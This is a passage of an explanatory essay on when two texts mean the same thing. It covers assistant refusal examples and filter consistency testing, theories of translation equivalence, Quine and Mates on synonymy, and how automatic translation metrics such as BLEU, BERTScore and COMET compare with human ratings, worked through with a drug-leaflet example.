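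Keeping that promise requires knowing which requests have the same meaning, and OpenAI's examples show how small the differences can be. In one, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume to work out how much explosive to buy. The assistant should refuse. In another, a user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size, and the assistant should answer using the formula for a sphere. The volume is the same in both cases, but the first user has stated a purpose, and OpenAI treats helping as an implicit endorsement of it.

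An assistant sometimes has to infer the purpose of a request from its context. "Where can I buy a rope?" is an ordinary question, but if the user has just said "I lost my job and I can't pay rent", OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to the possible risk of suicide and not to name shops. A filter that checked only the literal meaning of the question would miss that risk. The right reply can also depend on who is asking. Since December 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included extra principles for users under 18, so a teenager and an adult may properly receive different replies to the same words.

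A filter's consistency is hard to test. A researcher can submit each request in several wordings or languages and count how often the verdict changes. But the verdict may change because the filter made a mistake or because the rewording altered the meaning, perhaps by dropping a hint about the request's purpose. To tell which, the researcher has to judge whether the meaning stayed the same, which the test assumes.

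Even a fairly accurate filter can look erratic in such a test. Suppose it gives the right verdict, answer or refuse, on 95% of requests in every language, and its errors in different languages are independent. For any two languages, its verdicts will conflict on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of requests. Across ten languages, about 40% of requests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will get at least one wrong verdict. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a borderline request in English is usually borderline in Dutch too, and this would lower the figure. But accuracy is also unlikely to be equal in every language. A filter trained mostly on English examples will probably do worse in languages with few examples, and an average over all languages would not show this.

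Agreement alone is a poor target for developers, since a filter that refused every request would have perfect agreement. They also need to know how many harmful requests the filter answers and how many harmless ones it refuses in each language. Overall accuracy can be the same in two languages even when the filter is too lenient in one and too strict in the other.

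## What do translation scholars mean by equivalence?

Translation scholars use "equivalence" for the relation that makes one text count as a translation of another. Since the 1950s they have defined it in at least half a dozen incompatible ways, disagreeing about what has to stay the same, who gets to judge, and whether the relation holds in both directions. A developer who wants to know whether a filter treats a Dutch request like its English original faces a similar problem, because they have to decide when the two mean the same thing.

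### What grammar forces a translator to add

Jakobson's *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959) counts rewording within one language as a kind of translation and calls "equivalence in difference" the cardinal problem of language. Single words rarely match in meaning. For example, not every bachelor is a celibate, in the strict sense of someone bound not to marry, and the usual Russian word for cheese excludes cottage cheese. Whole messages can still match, because a translator can use more words. Chukchi, a Siberian language, had no word for a screw, so its speakers called it a "rotating nail".

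Jakobson thought that any language can express any fact, and that languages differ mainly in the facts they require a speaker to mention. A Russian translating "I hired a worker" has to decide whether the worker was a man or a woman and whether the hiring was completed, which the English doesn't specify. The Russian sentence, in turn, doesn't show whether the English had "a worker" or "the worker". Jakobson concluded that a sentence translated back and forth between the two languages could lose all its original content, though less is lost when the context is rich. He cited a colleague who compared this loss to a series of bad currency exchanges. He would accept a clumsy translation that kept the facts, but he thought poetry was untranslatable by definition, because its sounds and grammar also carry meaning.

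J. C. Catford, a British linguist, drew a more radical conclusion from the same observation. A Russian woman who says "ya prishla" conveys that she is female and that she came on foot. "Je suis arrivée" shows in writing that she is female but not how she travelled, and "I've arrived" shows neither. Catford held that the three sentences differ in meaning, and that a translator never transfers meaning but replaces a text with one that suits the same situation. As Fawcett reports in *Translation and Language*, Catford's condition was that the two texts be "interchangeable in a given situation".

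This gives a translator much freedom with grammar. Catford (1965), in *Translation Shifts*, called departures from grammatical parallels "shifts" and treated them as normal. For example, "advice" becomes the plural "des conseils". In one count, the French definite article, which looks like an exact counterpart of "the", had "the" as its English equivalent in only 64.6% of cases. The French version of the drug leaflet has two such shifts, since "pain" and "patients" have no article in English but become "la douleur" and "les patients". Catford would reject a version that matched the English word for word but was not normal French.

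He was less helpful on how to recognise the same situation. His method was to change one part of the source and see which part of the translation changed with it, but Fawcett objects that translators have too many options for this to work. "Il pleut averse" could be "it's pouring" or "it's bucketing down", depending on the translator's whim. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, adds that Catford invented nearly all his examples and never looked beyond the sentence. Catford conceded that it is a matter of opinion which features of a situation are relevant. In the leaflet, "may reduce" and "can reduce" are interchangeable if the relevant situation is "a patient with pain considers taking this drug", but not if it includes the evidence about the drug.

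### Matching the text or matching the response

The American linguist Eugene Nida worked on Bible translation, where readers' backgrounds vary widely. In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he therefore distinguished two kinds of equivalence. In formal equivalence, the translator matches the form and content of the source as closely as possible, renders each key term the same way throughout, and explains the rest in notes. In dynamic equivalence, the translator tries to give the new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers had. For example, when Paul tells the Romans to greet one another with "a holy kiss", a formal translator keeps the kiss and adds a footnote about ancient greetings. J. B. Phillips, whose New Testament Nida cites as a leading example of the dynamic approach, wrote "a hearty handshake all around".

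Nida defined a dynamic translation as the "closest natural equivalent" of the source. His test is whether a person who knows both languages and cultures well can say, "That is just the way we would say it." Such a person would reject "iron oxide" in place of "rust" in a Bible, even though it is chemically correct. Nida also objected to changing "demon possessed" to "mentally distressed", because that misrepresents how people of the time understood the world.

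The handshake seems to do the same. In a later book with Charles Taber, Nida ruled out translations that adapt the culture as well as the language, but Fawcett points out that he never made clear whether the handshake is such an adaptation. The French theorist Henri Meschonnic thought Nida's approach allowed any manipulation. Others have argued that a translation can't produce the same response as the original, since even two native speakers may interpret the same sentence differently. Nida admitted that a translator can't always be sure how the first readers responded.

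Nida's idea is easier to test on a medicine leaflet than on Scripture, because researchers can question the original's readers. They could ask English and French patients how many tablets they may take and compare the answers. But this would reveal a fault in the aim of matching readers' responses. If a fifth of English patients misread the dose, a French leaflet that a fifth of French patients misread would be dynamically equivalent but undesirable.

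Werner Koller, a scholar of translation writing in German in 1979, separated the things that can match. He listed five kinds of equivalence:

- denotative, for the things and facts the text refers to
- connotative, for register, dialect, emotional tone and the like
- text-normative, for the conventions of a kind of text, such as a contract or a set of instructions
- pragmatic, for what the readers expect and can understand
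- formal-aesthetic, for rhyme, rhythm, metaphor and other features of form

No translation can achieve all five. Koller expected the translator to analyse each text and rank the five for it. Pym, a translation theorist who has reviewed the book, remarks that this is about all Koller's six-page position offers on the subject. Most of the list corresponds to the layers of meaning in the leaflet, but commitment has no place of its own, and it is the layer on which the French leaflet is most doubtful. An assessor using Koller's list would have to decide whether the difference between "may" and "can" belongs with the facts, where it matters a great deal, or with the tone, where it might not.

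### Letting the function decide

Koller left it to the translator to rank the kinds of equivalence. The German scholar Juliane House requires a translation to have a function for its readers equivalent to the original's. In *Overt and covert translation*, she says that whether this is possible depends on which of two types the translation belongs to. An overt translation is openly a translation. A French reader of a Churchill speech knows that Churchill was addressing the British in 1940, so the speech can't do for that reader what it did for its first audience. A covert translation has the status of an original in its new setting. Business letters and tourist brochures are typical examples, since the new readers have as much use for them as the original readers did and needn't know they are reading a translation.

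In covert translation, House lets the translator apply a "cultural filter" that adjusts the text to the new readers' habits of communication. The adjustment has to rest on research comparing the two cultures, so a translator's impression that French readers prefer firmer instructions would not justify making them firmer.

Katharina Reiß and Hans Vermeer subordinated even function to the purpose of the translation, its *skopos* in Greek, which gives their theory its name. According to *A tale of two Skopos theories*, the usual history of the theory begins with a 1978 article by Vermeer and continues with a joint book in 1984. In the book, Reiß and Vermeer make purpose the highest rule, which determines whether to translate something, what to translate and how. A translator who treats the first chapter of Genesis as a magical text should reproduce the sound of the words before their sense,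 while one who treats it as information should convey the sense. Reiß and Vermeer conclude that no text has a single correct translation.

Equivalence then becomes a special case of adequacy. Reiß and Vermeer call a translation adequate if the translator's choices consistently suit its purpose, and equivalent only if it can also serve the same function in its culture as the source does in its own. An American campaign speech translated for Spanish-speaking voters can still ask for their votes, but a translation for newspaper readers in Spain can only inform them that a candidate asked for votes. Both versions may be adequate, but only the first could be equivalent. A short summary may also be adequate for a publisher deciding whether to buy a foreign novel. The EU's rules distinguish translation from summary, whereas Reiß and Vermeer's theory allows both to be adequate responses to different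 requests.

Reiss and Vermeer do require that the purpose be justifiable and that the result offer information about the source by simulating it. They therefore don't count as translation a poem by Ernst Jandl that rewrites Wordsworth's "My heart leaps up" as German words that sound like the English but make no sense. But they rank the purpose above the link with the source, and they write that the end justifies the means. That purpose could be a manufacturer's wish to sell more tablets. Christiane Nord, who translated their book into English, addressed this problem in her own work by adding a duty of loyalty, under which translators may not betray what the author intended or what readers expect of a translation.

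### One French leaflet, three verdicts

The French leaflet reads, "Ce médicament peut soulager la douleur chez certains adultes. Les patients ne doivent pas prendre plus de quatre comprimés par jour." People would disagree about whether it is a good translation.

Under formal equivalence, Nida would look for consistent terms and minimal adjustment, and would find two faults. The advice in "should not" has become a prohibition, and "peut" no longer distinguishes "may" from "can". French has a closer form for possibility, "il se peut que", roughly "it may be that". Catford quotes a translation of "This may reach you before I arrive" that begins this way. A formal translator could use this form here or add a note.

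A translator aiming for dynamic equivalence would reject "il se peut que", because leaflets aren't normally worded that way and a French pharmacist wouldn't say it. The translator would probably choose the prohibition. Nida wrote that when a translation is meant to make people act, the translator wants it to be so clear that no one can misunderstand. The "closest natural equivalent" has to be both close and natural, but he gives no method for trading one against the other.

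House would first classify the leaflet as a candidate for covert translation, since a French patient has no interest in its English origins. In *An Interview with Juliane House*, she says that instructions for use need a different treatment from literary texts or advertisements. French leaflets often state the maximum dose as an order ("ne pas dépasser", do not exceed). If a study confirmed that English leaflets tend to advise where French ones forbid, that would justify "ne doivent pas". Without such a study, the change is an unexplained mismatch. The same principle counts against replacing "les patients" with "vous". Real French leaflets do use "vous", but real English leaflets also address the reader as "you", so the source text is itself unusual and a difference between the cultures doesn't explain its wording.

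Reiß and Vermeer would judge the French by who ordered the translation and why. For a patient, they could approve it as it stands. But if a French court had to decide whether the English leaflet warned patients strongly enough, "ne doivent pas" would mislead the judges on the point in dispute. The translator should then write something weaker, such as "il est recommandé de ne pas", or print "should not" in brackets.

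None of them would accept the version without "not" for any ordinary purpose. They disagree about adjustments that somebody could defend. A similarity score is computed without information about the reader or the purpose, so relying on one may lead to different decisions about which versions to accept.

### Who decides, and does it work backwards?

Gideon Toury, an Israeli scholar, studies how the texts that a culture accepts as translations relate to their sources, instead of asking what translators ought to preserve. He treats equivalence as whatever relation the culture's norms require. Pym, in *Exploring Translation Theories*, describes those norms as an informal consensus about what to expect from a translator. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation*, Toury (1995) says that translating means playing a social role as well as producing a certain kind of utterance, and he objects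 to reducing it to what any branch of linguistics would recognise as a translation. On this approach, Jandl's nonsense could qualify as equivalent, and so could the French stage versions of ancient plays from the 17th and 18th centuries, whose characters behaved like Frenchmen of the day. Reiß and Vermeer mention these plays as texts that may once have counted as equivalent but now look like travesties.

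A regulator could use Toury's account to learn what the public expects, but not to tell a good translation from a bad one that nobody has checked. A French leaflet that dropped the negation from its dose limit would remain a translation for as long as French readers took it for one. Toury would record the reversed limit as part of the leaflet's relation to its source. He could also record that the leaflet broke a norm, since French patients surely expect it to give the same dose as the original, but a patient who can't read English would not discover the error.

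The remaining disagreement is about whether equivalence holds in both directions. Pym, in *What is a Translation Theory?*, separates natural from directional equivalence. Under natural equivalence, two expressions have equal value before anyone translates them, so the direction of translation doesn't matter. For example, English speakers fear Friday the 13th and Spanish speakers fear Tuesday the 13th, so each date can be translated as the other. Directional equivalence results from a translator's decision, and translating back may produce a different expression. A translator might render the Greek for "holy kiss" as "hearty handshake", but nobody translating "hearty handshake" into Greek would choose the words for "holy kiss".

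The leaflet shows what this can do to a text. A second translator, working from the French alone, could reasonably write:

> This medicine can relieve pain in some adults. Patients must not take more than four tablets a day.

Each translator made a defensible choice, but "may reduce" has become "can relieve" and advice has become a ban. So equivalence in this loose sense at each step doesn't guarantee that the last text is equivalent to the first. For the same reason, two translations in a row that are each exempt from the EU's marking rules can produce an unmarked paraphrase.

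| Account | What has to stay the same | Who judges | Does it work backwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobson | The facts the message conveys | Someone comparing the two languages | Often not for a lone sentence; better with context |
| Catford | The situation that both texts fit | A competent bilingual | Yes, within that situation |
| Nida, formal | Form and content | A reader checking against the source | Mostly |
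| Nida, dynamic | The readers' response | A person at home in both cultures | Not reliably |
| Koller | Whichever kinds rank highest | The translator, text by text | Depends on the ranking |
| House | The function of the text | An analyst comparing both texts | Not reliably after a cultural filter |
| Reiß and Vermeer | Whatever the purpose requires | The translator and whoever ordered the work | Only in exceptional cases |
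| Toury | Whatever local norms require | The receiving culture | No reason to expect it |

Two-way entailment, the logical test of sameness, is symmetric by definition, so it fits most of the accounts in the table poorly. Later accounts tend to judge a translation more by its reader and less by its source, though the shift has not been steady, and some scholars abandoned the term "equivalence". Mary Snell-Hornby called it "an illusion of symmetry between languages". Pym replies that the early theorists meant something else and used the word for cases like Friday and Tuesday, where only the function corresponds and the forms don't. House (2001), in *Translation Quality Assessment*, traces rival ways of evaluating translations to different concepts of meaning. If she is right, refining the definition of equivalence will not end the dispute.

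### Quine's rabbit

Jakobson and Nida both treat the source text as having a definite content, which a translator can keep or lose. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine denied that it has one. He published an early version of his argument in the same 1959 collection as Jakobson's essay and the full version in *Word and Object* in 1960.

1. A linguist arrives among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess.
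2. To test the guess, the linguist says "gavagai?" on various occasions and notes when people agree. They agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when none is.
3. Other translations fit this evidence equally well. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and there is also a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit is also pointing at a part and a stage.
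4. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes would favour "rabbit" and a no would favour "rabbit part". But the linguist can't ask this without knowing the local word for "same", and that translation is also a guess.
5. One guess can always compensate for another. If people answer yes, the linguist may decide that their word means "same" and "gavagai" means "rabbit", or that their word means "belongs to the same animal as" and "gavagai" means "rabbit part".
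6. Two complete translation manuals could therefore fit everything that people say, or would say if asked, and still contradict each other. In Quine's view nothing else determines what words mean, so there is no fact about which manual is right.

Jakobson had noticed part of this problem. He wrote that pointing will not teach anyone whether "cheese" names this piece, any Camembert, any milk product or any food, but he thought that more words would settle the question. Quine's fourth and fifth steps are meant to show that using more words also means making more guesses.

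The example proves less than people often suppose, as Quine acknowledged in 1970. It shows that the reference of a single word is open, but the whole sentence "There's a rabbit" is true on the same occasions under either manual. For whole sentences, Quine relied on a different argument. Scientists could in principle hold rival theories that agree on every possible observation. Someone translating a foreign physicist could then attribute either theory to the physicist, and nothing observable would rule out either one.

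Noam Chomsky replied that in every science the evidence is compatible with more than one theory, and physicists don't conclude from this that there are no facts about physics. Quine answered that translation is worse off, because the choice between translation manuals would remain open even if all the facts of physics were settled. Chomsky's reply therefore works only for someone who thinks there are facts about meaning beyond physics and behaviour, which Quine doubted. John Searle thought there were such facts. He took it as plain that he knows whether he means a rabbit or a rabbit part, and concluded that any argument implying otherwise must rest on a false premise, namely that only outward behaviour counts.

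Gareth Evans attacked the fifth step in 1975, and his objection seems more damaging because it stays closer to Quine's own evidence. Suppose speakers also have a word for "white" and combine it with "gavagai". If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, they should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they refuse, the linguist has to reinterpret "white" as "part of a white animal", and then explain why the same word works normally for paper and snow. The linguist can keep adding such repairs, but they make it harder to explain how speakers understand combinations they have never heard before. A defender of Quine can answer that convenience for the linguist is not a fact about the language, but Evans at least gives a reason to prefer one manual.

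Donald Davidson accepted much of the indeterminacy and thought it harmless. A thermometer may read 20 in Celsius or 68 in Fahrenheit, and no one concludes that there is no fact about the temperature. Likewise, what matters in translation is whatever all the acceptable translation manuals have in common.

### Can any two expressions be synonyms?

Quine's difficulty was with a foreign language. In a paper of 1950 called *Synonymity*, Benson Mates found one between two expressions of the same language that everyone agrees are synonyms. Rudolf Carnap had proposed that two sentences mean the same if their makers built them in the same way out of parts that match in what they must apply to. Mates showed that even this strict standard fails if synonyms are supposed to be interchangeable everywhere. An example that Alonzo Church used in reply makes the argument easier to follow. Take "fortnight"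 and "fourteen days":

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the wait lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a fortnight.
- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that the wait lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted fourteen days.

The first sentence looks true, but the second looks false, because anyone who has met a person who thinks a fortnight is ten days might well doubt it. Yet the sentences differ only in one expression, which the second replaces with a synonym. If synonyms can always replace each other without turning a truth into a falsehood, "fortnight" and "fourteen days" are not synonyms. The same argument works for any two different expressions, so by this test there are no synonyms.

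Church answered in 1954 by translating the two sentences into German. German has no single word for a fortnight, so a translator would use the phrase for a period of fourteen days in both. The two then become one German sentence, which can't be both true and false. Church concluded that the doubter was really in doubt about English words, specifically whether people who accept a sentence with "fortnight" would also accept one with "fourteen days". This is a persuasive account of what goes wrong in ordinary cases, but Mates could reply that the German has lost the distinction. Church's argument assumes that the translation was faithful, which a sceptic about sameness of meaning has no reason to grant.

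Hilary Putnam accepted Mates's result and revised the theory so that the meaning of a sentence depends on its pattern as well as its parts. The pattern includes whether a word occurs twice, so "All Greeks are Greeks" and "All Greeks are Hellenes" differ in meaning even if "Greek" and "Hellene" do not. On this view words can still be synonymous but few sentences are, and every paraphrase that varies a repeated word would count as a change in meaning.

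Saul Kripke suggested in 1979 that the problem comes from how people report beliefs. His Pierre grows up in France, hears about London and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without a dictionary and says "London is not pretty". He never realises that London is Londres, so he continues to accept the French sentence. A translator who reports his beliefs in English in the usual way will say that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, although he has made no error of logic. Yet "Londres" is as good a translation of "London" as there could be. So when swapping one word for another in a belief report goes wrong, the cause need not be a difference in meaning, and this makes Mates's argument much weaker against synonyms in general.

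### Sameness for a stated purpose

A rule that limits sameness to a purpose escapes most of Quine's argument. His rival manuals agree about every situation that speakers could test, whereas the leaflet that lost its "not" differs from the source on whether a patient may take a fifth tablet. Someone could translate "comprimé" as "undetached tablet part" and adjust the counting words to suit, and the patient would still take the same dose. If the test is whether a patient who follows the French could exceed the dose in the English, every manual that Quine would allow gives the same answer. This applies Davidson's point about the thermometer to what people do.

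Most disputes over real translations aren't of Quine's kind. French and English speakers can say whether "peut soulager" still fits if the drug has never helped anyone, so an assessor could look for evidence of the difference between "may" and "can". But speakers can't tell the assessor whether the difference is big enough to matter, because that depends on the purpose. The AI Act's marking exemption refers to the "semantics" of the input without specifying for whom or for what, so two assessors could agree on every fact about the French leaflet and still disagree about whether its semantics had changed.

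Quine's doubts have more force the further a sentence is from anything observable, so they matter much less for a dose limit than for a New Testament sentence containing the Greek word *tapeinos*. English Bibles have "humble", but Nida explains that in the Greek world the word was an insult, meaning low or degraded, and that the early Christians, many of them from the lower classes, adopted it as the name of a virtue. Translating it as "humble" loses the insult, and translating it as "degraded" loses the virtue. A stated purpose, such as use in a church service, would help a translator choose but would provide little to check the result against.

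Mates's argument matters when a text is used as a report of what somebody said, knew or believed. Suppose a patient's notes record "She understood that she should stop after a fortnight", and an AI system asked to tidy them changes "a fortnight" to "fourteen days". The new wording works as well or better for the next nurse, who needs to know when the treatment ends. But for a court that wants to know whether the patient understood the instruction, the new sentence may be false, because she may have thought that a fortnight was ten days. The AI system should have kept "a fortnight", even though the two expressions have the same dictionary meaning.

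Human translators can usually find out which case they are in. Reiß and Vermeer could base their theory on a translation's purpose because a translator normally has a commission and a client who will answer questions. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and types "translate" tells it much less. The chatbot could ask what the translation is for, but few users would put up with that for a short leaflet, and the translation may later reach a reader neither of them had in mind.

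## How do similarity and translation-quality scores work, and how well do they match people?

By most translation scholars' accounts, judging equivalence takes a person who can read both texts and knows what the translation is for. Developers who compare translation systems on thousands of passages can't pay people to do this after every change, so they rely on automatic scores, which fall into three main families. Word-overlap scores count the words and phrases that two texts share. Embedding scores compare the lists of numbers that a model assigns to each text. Trained translation metrics are models that have learned from human ratings to predict how a person would rate a translation.

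Researchers designed most of these scores to compare a machine translation with a reference, a human translation of the same text. For a paraphrase or an edit, the source can serve as the reference because both texts are in the same language. Some scores for the drug leaflet can therefore be calculated by hand.

### Word overlap

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, the best-known word-overlap score, in 2002. A program computes it in four steps:

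1. List every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output.
2. For each length, find the share of runs that also occur in the reference (p₁ for single words, p₂ for pairs, and so on). A run counts only as often as the reference contains it, so an output gains nothing by repeating "the".
3. Multiply the four shares and take the fourth root.
4. If the output is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the output. Without this penalty, the output "Take more than four tablets" could score well by leaving out most of the leaflet.

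BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼, where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is long enough. The table shows this calculation for the leaflet, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Output | Words matched | Pairs | Threes | Fours | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation dropped | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 14 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Hedge dropped | 15 of 16 | 12 of 15 | 9 of 14 | 8 of 13 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
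| Reworded | 16 of 18 | 10 of 17 | 6 of 16 | 3 of 15 | 1 | 0.45 |
| French | 1 of 21 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 |

The dangerous version scores highest, and the faithful rewording comes third, behind the version that overstates the drug's effect. Deleting "not" breaks one two-word run, two three-word runs and three four-word runs, and deleting "some" would have lowered the score by the same amount. The rewording loses far more because it moves "in some adults" to the front, which breaks every run that crosses the join. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, describe the severe limitation of such scores as penalising correct translations that depart from the reference's wording.

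Several variants soften the penalty for inexact word matches. One of them, chrF, counts matching runs of characters, so "reduces" gets partial credit against "reduce". But "not" has only three characters, so chrF penalizes its loss even less than a word count does.

### Embeddings and thresholds

An embedding score usually measures the angle between two lists of numbers. For lists u and v, the cosine similarity is

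cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|),

where |u| is the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … . For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A multilingual model also gives similar lists to a word and its translation, so a program can compare the French leaflet directly with the English one.

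Models learn embeddings largely from which words appear near each other. "Reduces" and "increases" both appear between "the drug" and words like "pain", "risk" or "blood pressure", so they get similar embeddings even though they mean opposite things. The word "not" occurs in texts on every subject, so it is weak evidence of how a text will be used.

A simple way to embed a whole text is to average the embeddings of its words, but removing a "not" can barely change that average. Suppose that the embeddings of the leaflet's 18 words are equally long and all at right angles, so that no word resembles any other. Removing any single word leaves a cosine of √(17/18), or 0.97, with the original. The rewording replaces "reduce" with "ease" and "not" with "no". If the new words were unrelated to the old ones, its cosine would be 16/18, or 0.89. It scores higher than the version without "not" only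 if each new word has a cosine of about 0.75 or more with the word it replaces. Current models do better because they adjust each word's embedding to the words around it, and developers can train them on pairs of sentences that people have labelled as contradictory. How much better they do depends on whether the training pairs included the kind of contradiction that matters.

BERTScore compares individual tokens (the whole words or pieces of words that a model processes) instead of averaging their vectors. For each token in the output, it finds the token in the reference with the highest cosine similarity. The mean of these values is the precision, and the same calculation from the reference to the output gives the recall. The score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Because tokens can match from any position, moving "in some adults"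 lowers the score only slightly.

Deleting "not" still lowers the score only slightly. Suppose that "ease" matches "reduce" at 0.8, "no" matches "not" at 0.8, the best match for a deleted "not" is 0.5, and every other word matches itself at 1. The faithful rewording then scores 0.978, which is lower than the 0.986 for the version without "not". In practice, the deletion would also change the numbers for the neighbouring words, but only one of the 18 words is missing. A related score called YiSi-1 gives more weight to rare words, which helps with names and technical terms but not with "not", one of the most common words in English.

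Someone has to choose a threshold to turn any of these scores into a verdict, because the formulas don't set one. A cosine of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the meaning has survived. The usual method is to collect pairs that people have already judged and pick the threshold that gives a tolerable mix of false approvals and false rejections. With the invented numbers above, no threshold works for the leaflet, since any that accepts the rewording also accepts the reversed dose limit.

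The metrics also use different scales, so a regulator couldn't simply require "a score of at least 0.9". Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, calculated how far apart two translation systems must be on each scale before there is an 80% chance that human ratings also show a significant difference. The gap was 3 points for BLEU on its usual scale of 0 to 100, 0.014 for BERTScore and 0.0078 for YiSi-1. On MetricX-24, 0 is perfect and 25 is the worst score, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026).

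### Metrics trained on human ratings

Trained metrics replace the fixed formula with one learned from people's ratings. The best known, COMET, uses a multilingual model to turn the source, translation and reference into embeddings, and a further network to combine them into one score. Training adjusts the model to bring that score close to the ratings people gave the same translations. The 2022 version was trained mainly on ratings collected between 2017 and 2019 at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. COMETKiwi, a related metric, uses only the source and the translation. This makes it useful for checking new translations, because someone who already had a good reference wouldn't need the machine's version.

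Google's MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained Gemma 3, an openly available language model, in two stages. They first used scores between 0 and 100 that mostly non-expert raters had given to translations in nearly 50 language pairs. They then used a mixture of those scores and more detailed ratings by professional translators, which existed for only seven pairs. Only some of the training examples had a reference. In tests, leaving out the reference made little difference. For English to German, the metric agreed with people about which of two translations was better 55.5% of the time with a reference and 54.8% without, and for English to Spanish it did slightly better without.

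A trained metric can learn to lower its score for a lost "not" only from examples where a similar error lowered the rating. Juraska and colleagues add synthetic examples of failures that are too rare in the real ratings, including translations that omit content and fluent translations unrelated to the source, which helps with gross failures. Almaghout and colleagues say the main weaknesses of trained metrics are that they perform poorly on unfamiliar languages and subjects and that their scores are hard to explain.

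### How people rate translations, and how often they agree

The professional translators' ratings used in MetricX followed a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and labels it minor or major. The usual formula subtracts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. Error Span Annotation (ESA), a newer and quicker scheme, drops the categories. The annotator marks the errors and their severity, then sets a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect").

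If an annotator marked one major error in the leaflet without "not", MQM would give it a penalty of 5. The leaflet without its hedges has lost both "may" and "some". It would get 10 if the annotator considered both losses major, twice the penalty for the reversed dose limit, and 2 if the annotator considered both minor. WMT26 (2026), the latest edition of the conference, defines a minor error as one that does "not impact the core message" and a major one as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source. The MQM formula only adds up the penalties, so an annotator still has to decide whether "may" belongs to the core message.

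Almaghout and colleagues measured how often annotators make the same choices, using English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations that three sets of annotators had rated independently under MQM. They measured agreement on the total scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha fell well short of 0.667, the customary minimum for drawing tentative conclusions. They then treated one person's marked errors as the answer key for another's and computed F1, as in BERTScore.

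| What had to match | F1 between two people | F1 between people and four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Some overlap between marked errors | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Awkward wording | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| No error in the passage | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.15 |

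Annotators agreed nearly twice as well about mistranslations and omissions as about awkward wording, which is encouraging for a test of whether meaning is preserved. They hardly agreed on which passages had no errors. The passages were several paragraphs long, and Almaghout and colleagues suggest that annotators often differ over whether a small imperfection in a nearly perfect translation of that length counts as an error.

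Much of the disagreement comes from people overlooking errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested a scheme called RATE, in which skilled professional translators grade errors on a five-point scale. These translators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, but the WMT annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the translators found. An annotator may therefore find no errors in a translation because they were less skilled or more hurried than another annotator.

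Agreement between people sets only a loose limit on how well automatic scores can perform. Researchers often treat it as a ceiling, reasoning that no program can match two people who contradict each other, but a program whose scores fall in the middle of the range of human opinion can agree with each person better than they agree with one another. Careful annotators working together can also produce a better answer key than any of them would alone. Low agreement does limit how much a test against a single annotator can establish, because a program may lose marks for finding an error that the annotator missed.

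### Ranking systems against judging one passage

WMT compares automatic scores with human ratings every year. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scoring programs across 16 language pairs, most with around 20 translation systems. They asked whether each program ranked pairs of translation systems as people did, and whether it picked the better of two translations of the same passage. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for the 14 language pairs that had references.

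| Program | What it uses | Ranking two systems | Ranking two translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | An AI judge without a reference | 85 | 49 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings | 79 | 56 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 79 | 55 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 77 | 55 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 77 | 54 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | 71 | 53 |
| COMET (2022) | Trained on ratings | 71 | 54 |
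| COMETKiwi (2022) | Trained on ratings, no reference | 53 | 48 |
| Sentinel, output only | The translation, without source or reference | 57 | 49 |
| Sentinel, source only | The source, without the translation | 51 | 19 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a passage the same score, so it can be right only when people rated the two translations equally. Its result suggests that about 19% of the pairs were ties. Ordering the remaining pairs by coin toss would be right on about 40% of all pairs, which serves as a baseline for the right-hand column. The best program was right on 56%.

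The other sentinel is more troubling because its score depends only on the translation, so it can't reflect whether the source's meaning has survived. Yet on single passages it matched GPT-4.1 at 49% and slightly beat COMETKiwi. Lavie and colleagues include the sentinels to expose programs that succeed through irrelevant clues, and they note that the sentinels ranked low. That is true for ranking systems, but on single passages much of the agreement between automatic scores and people seems to come from fluency and other qualities that anyone can assess without knowing what the source said.

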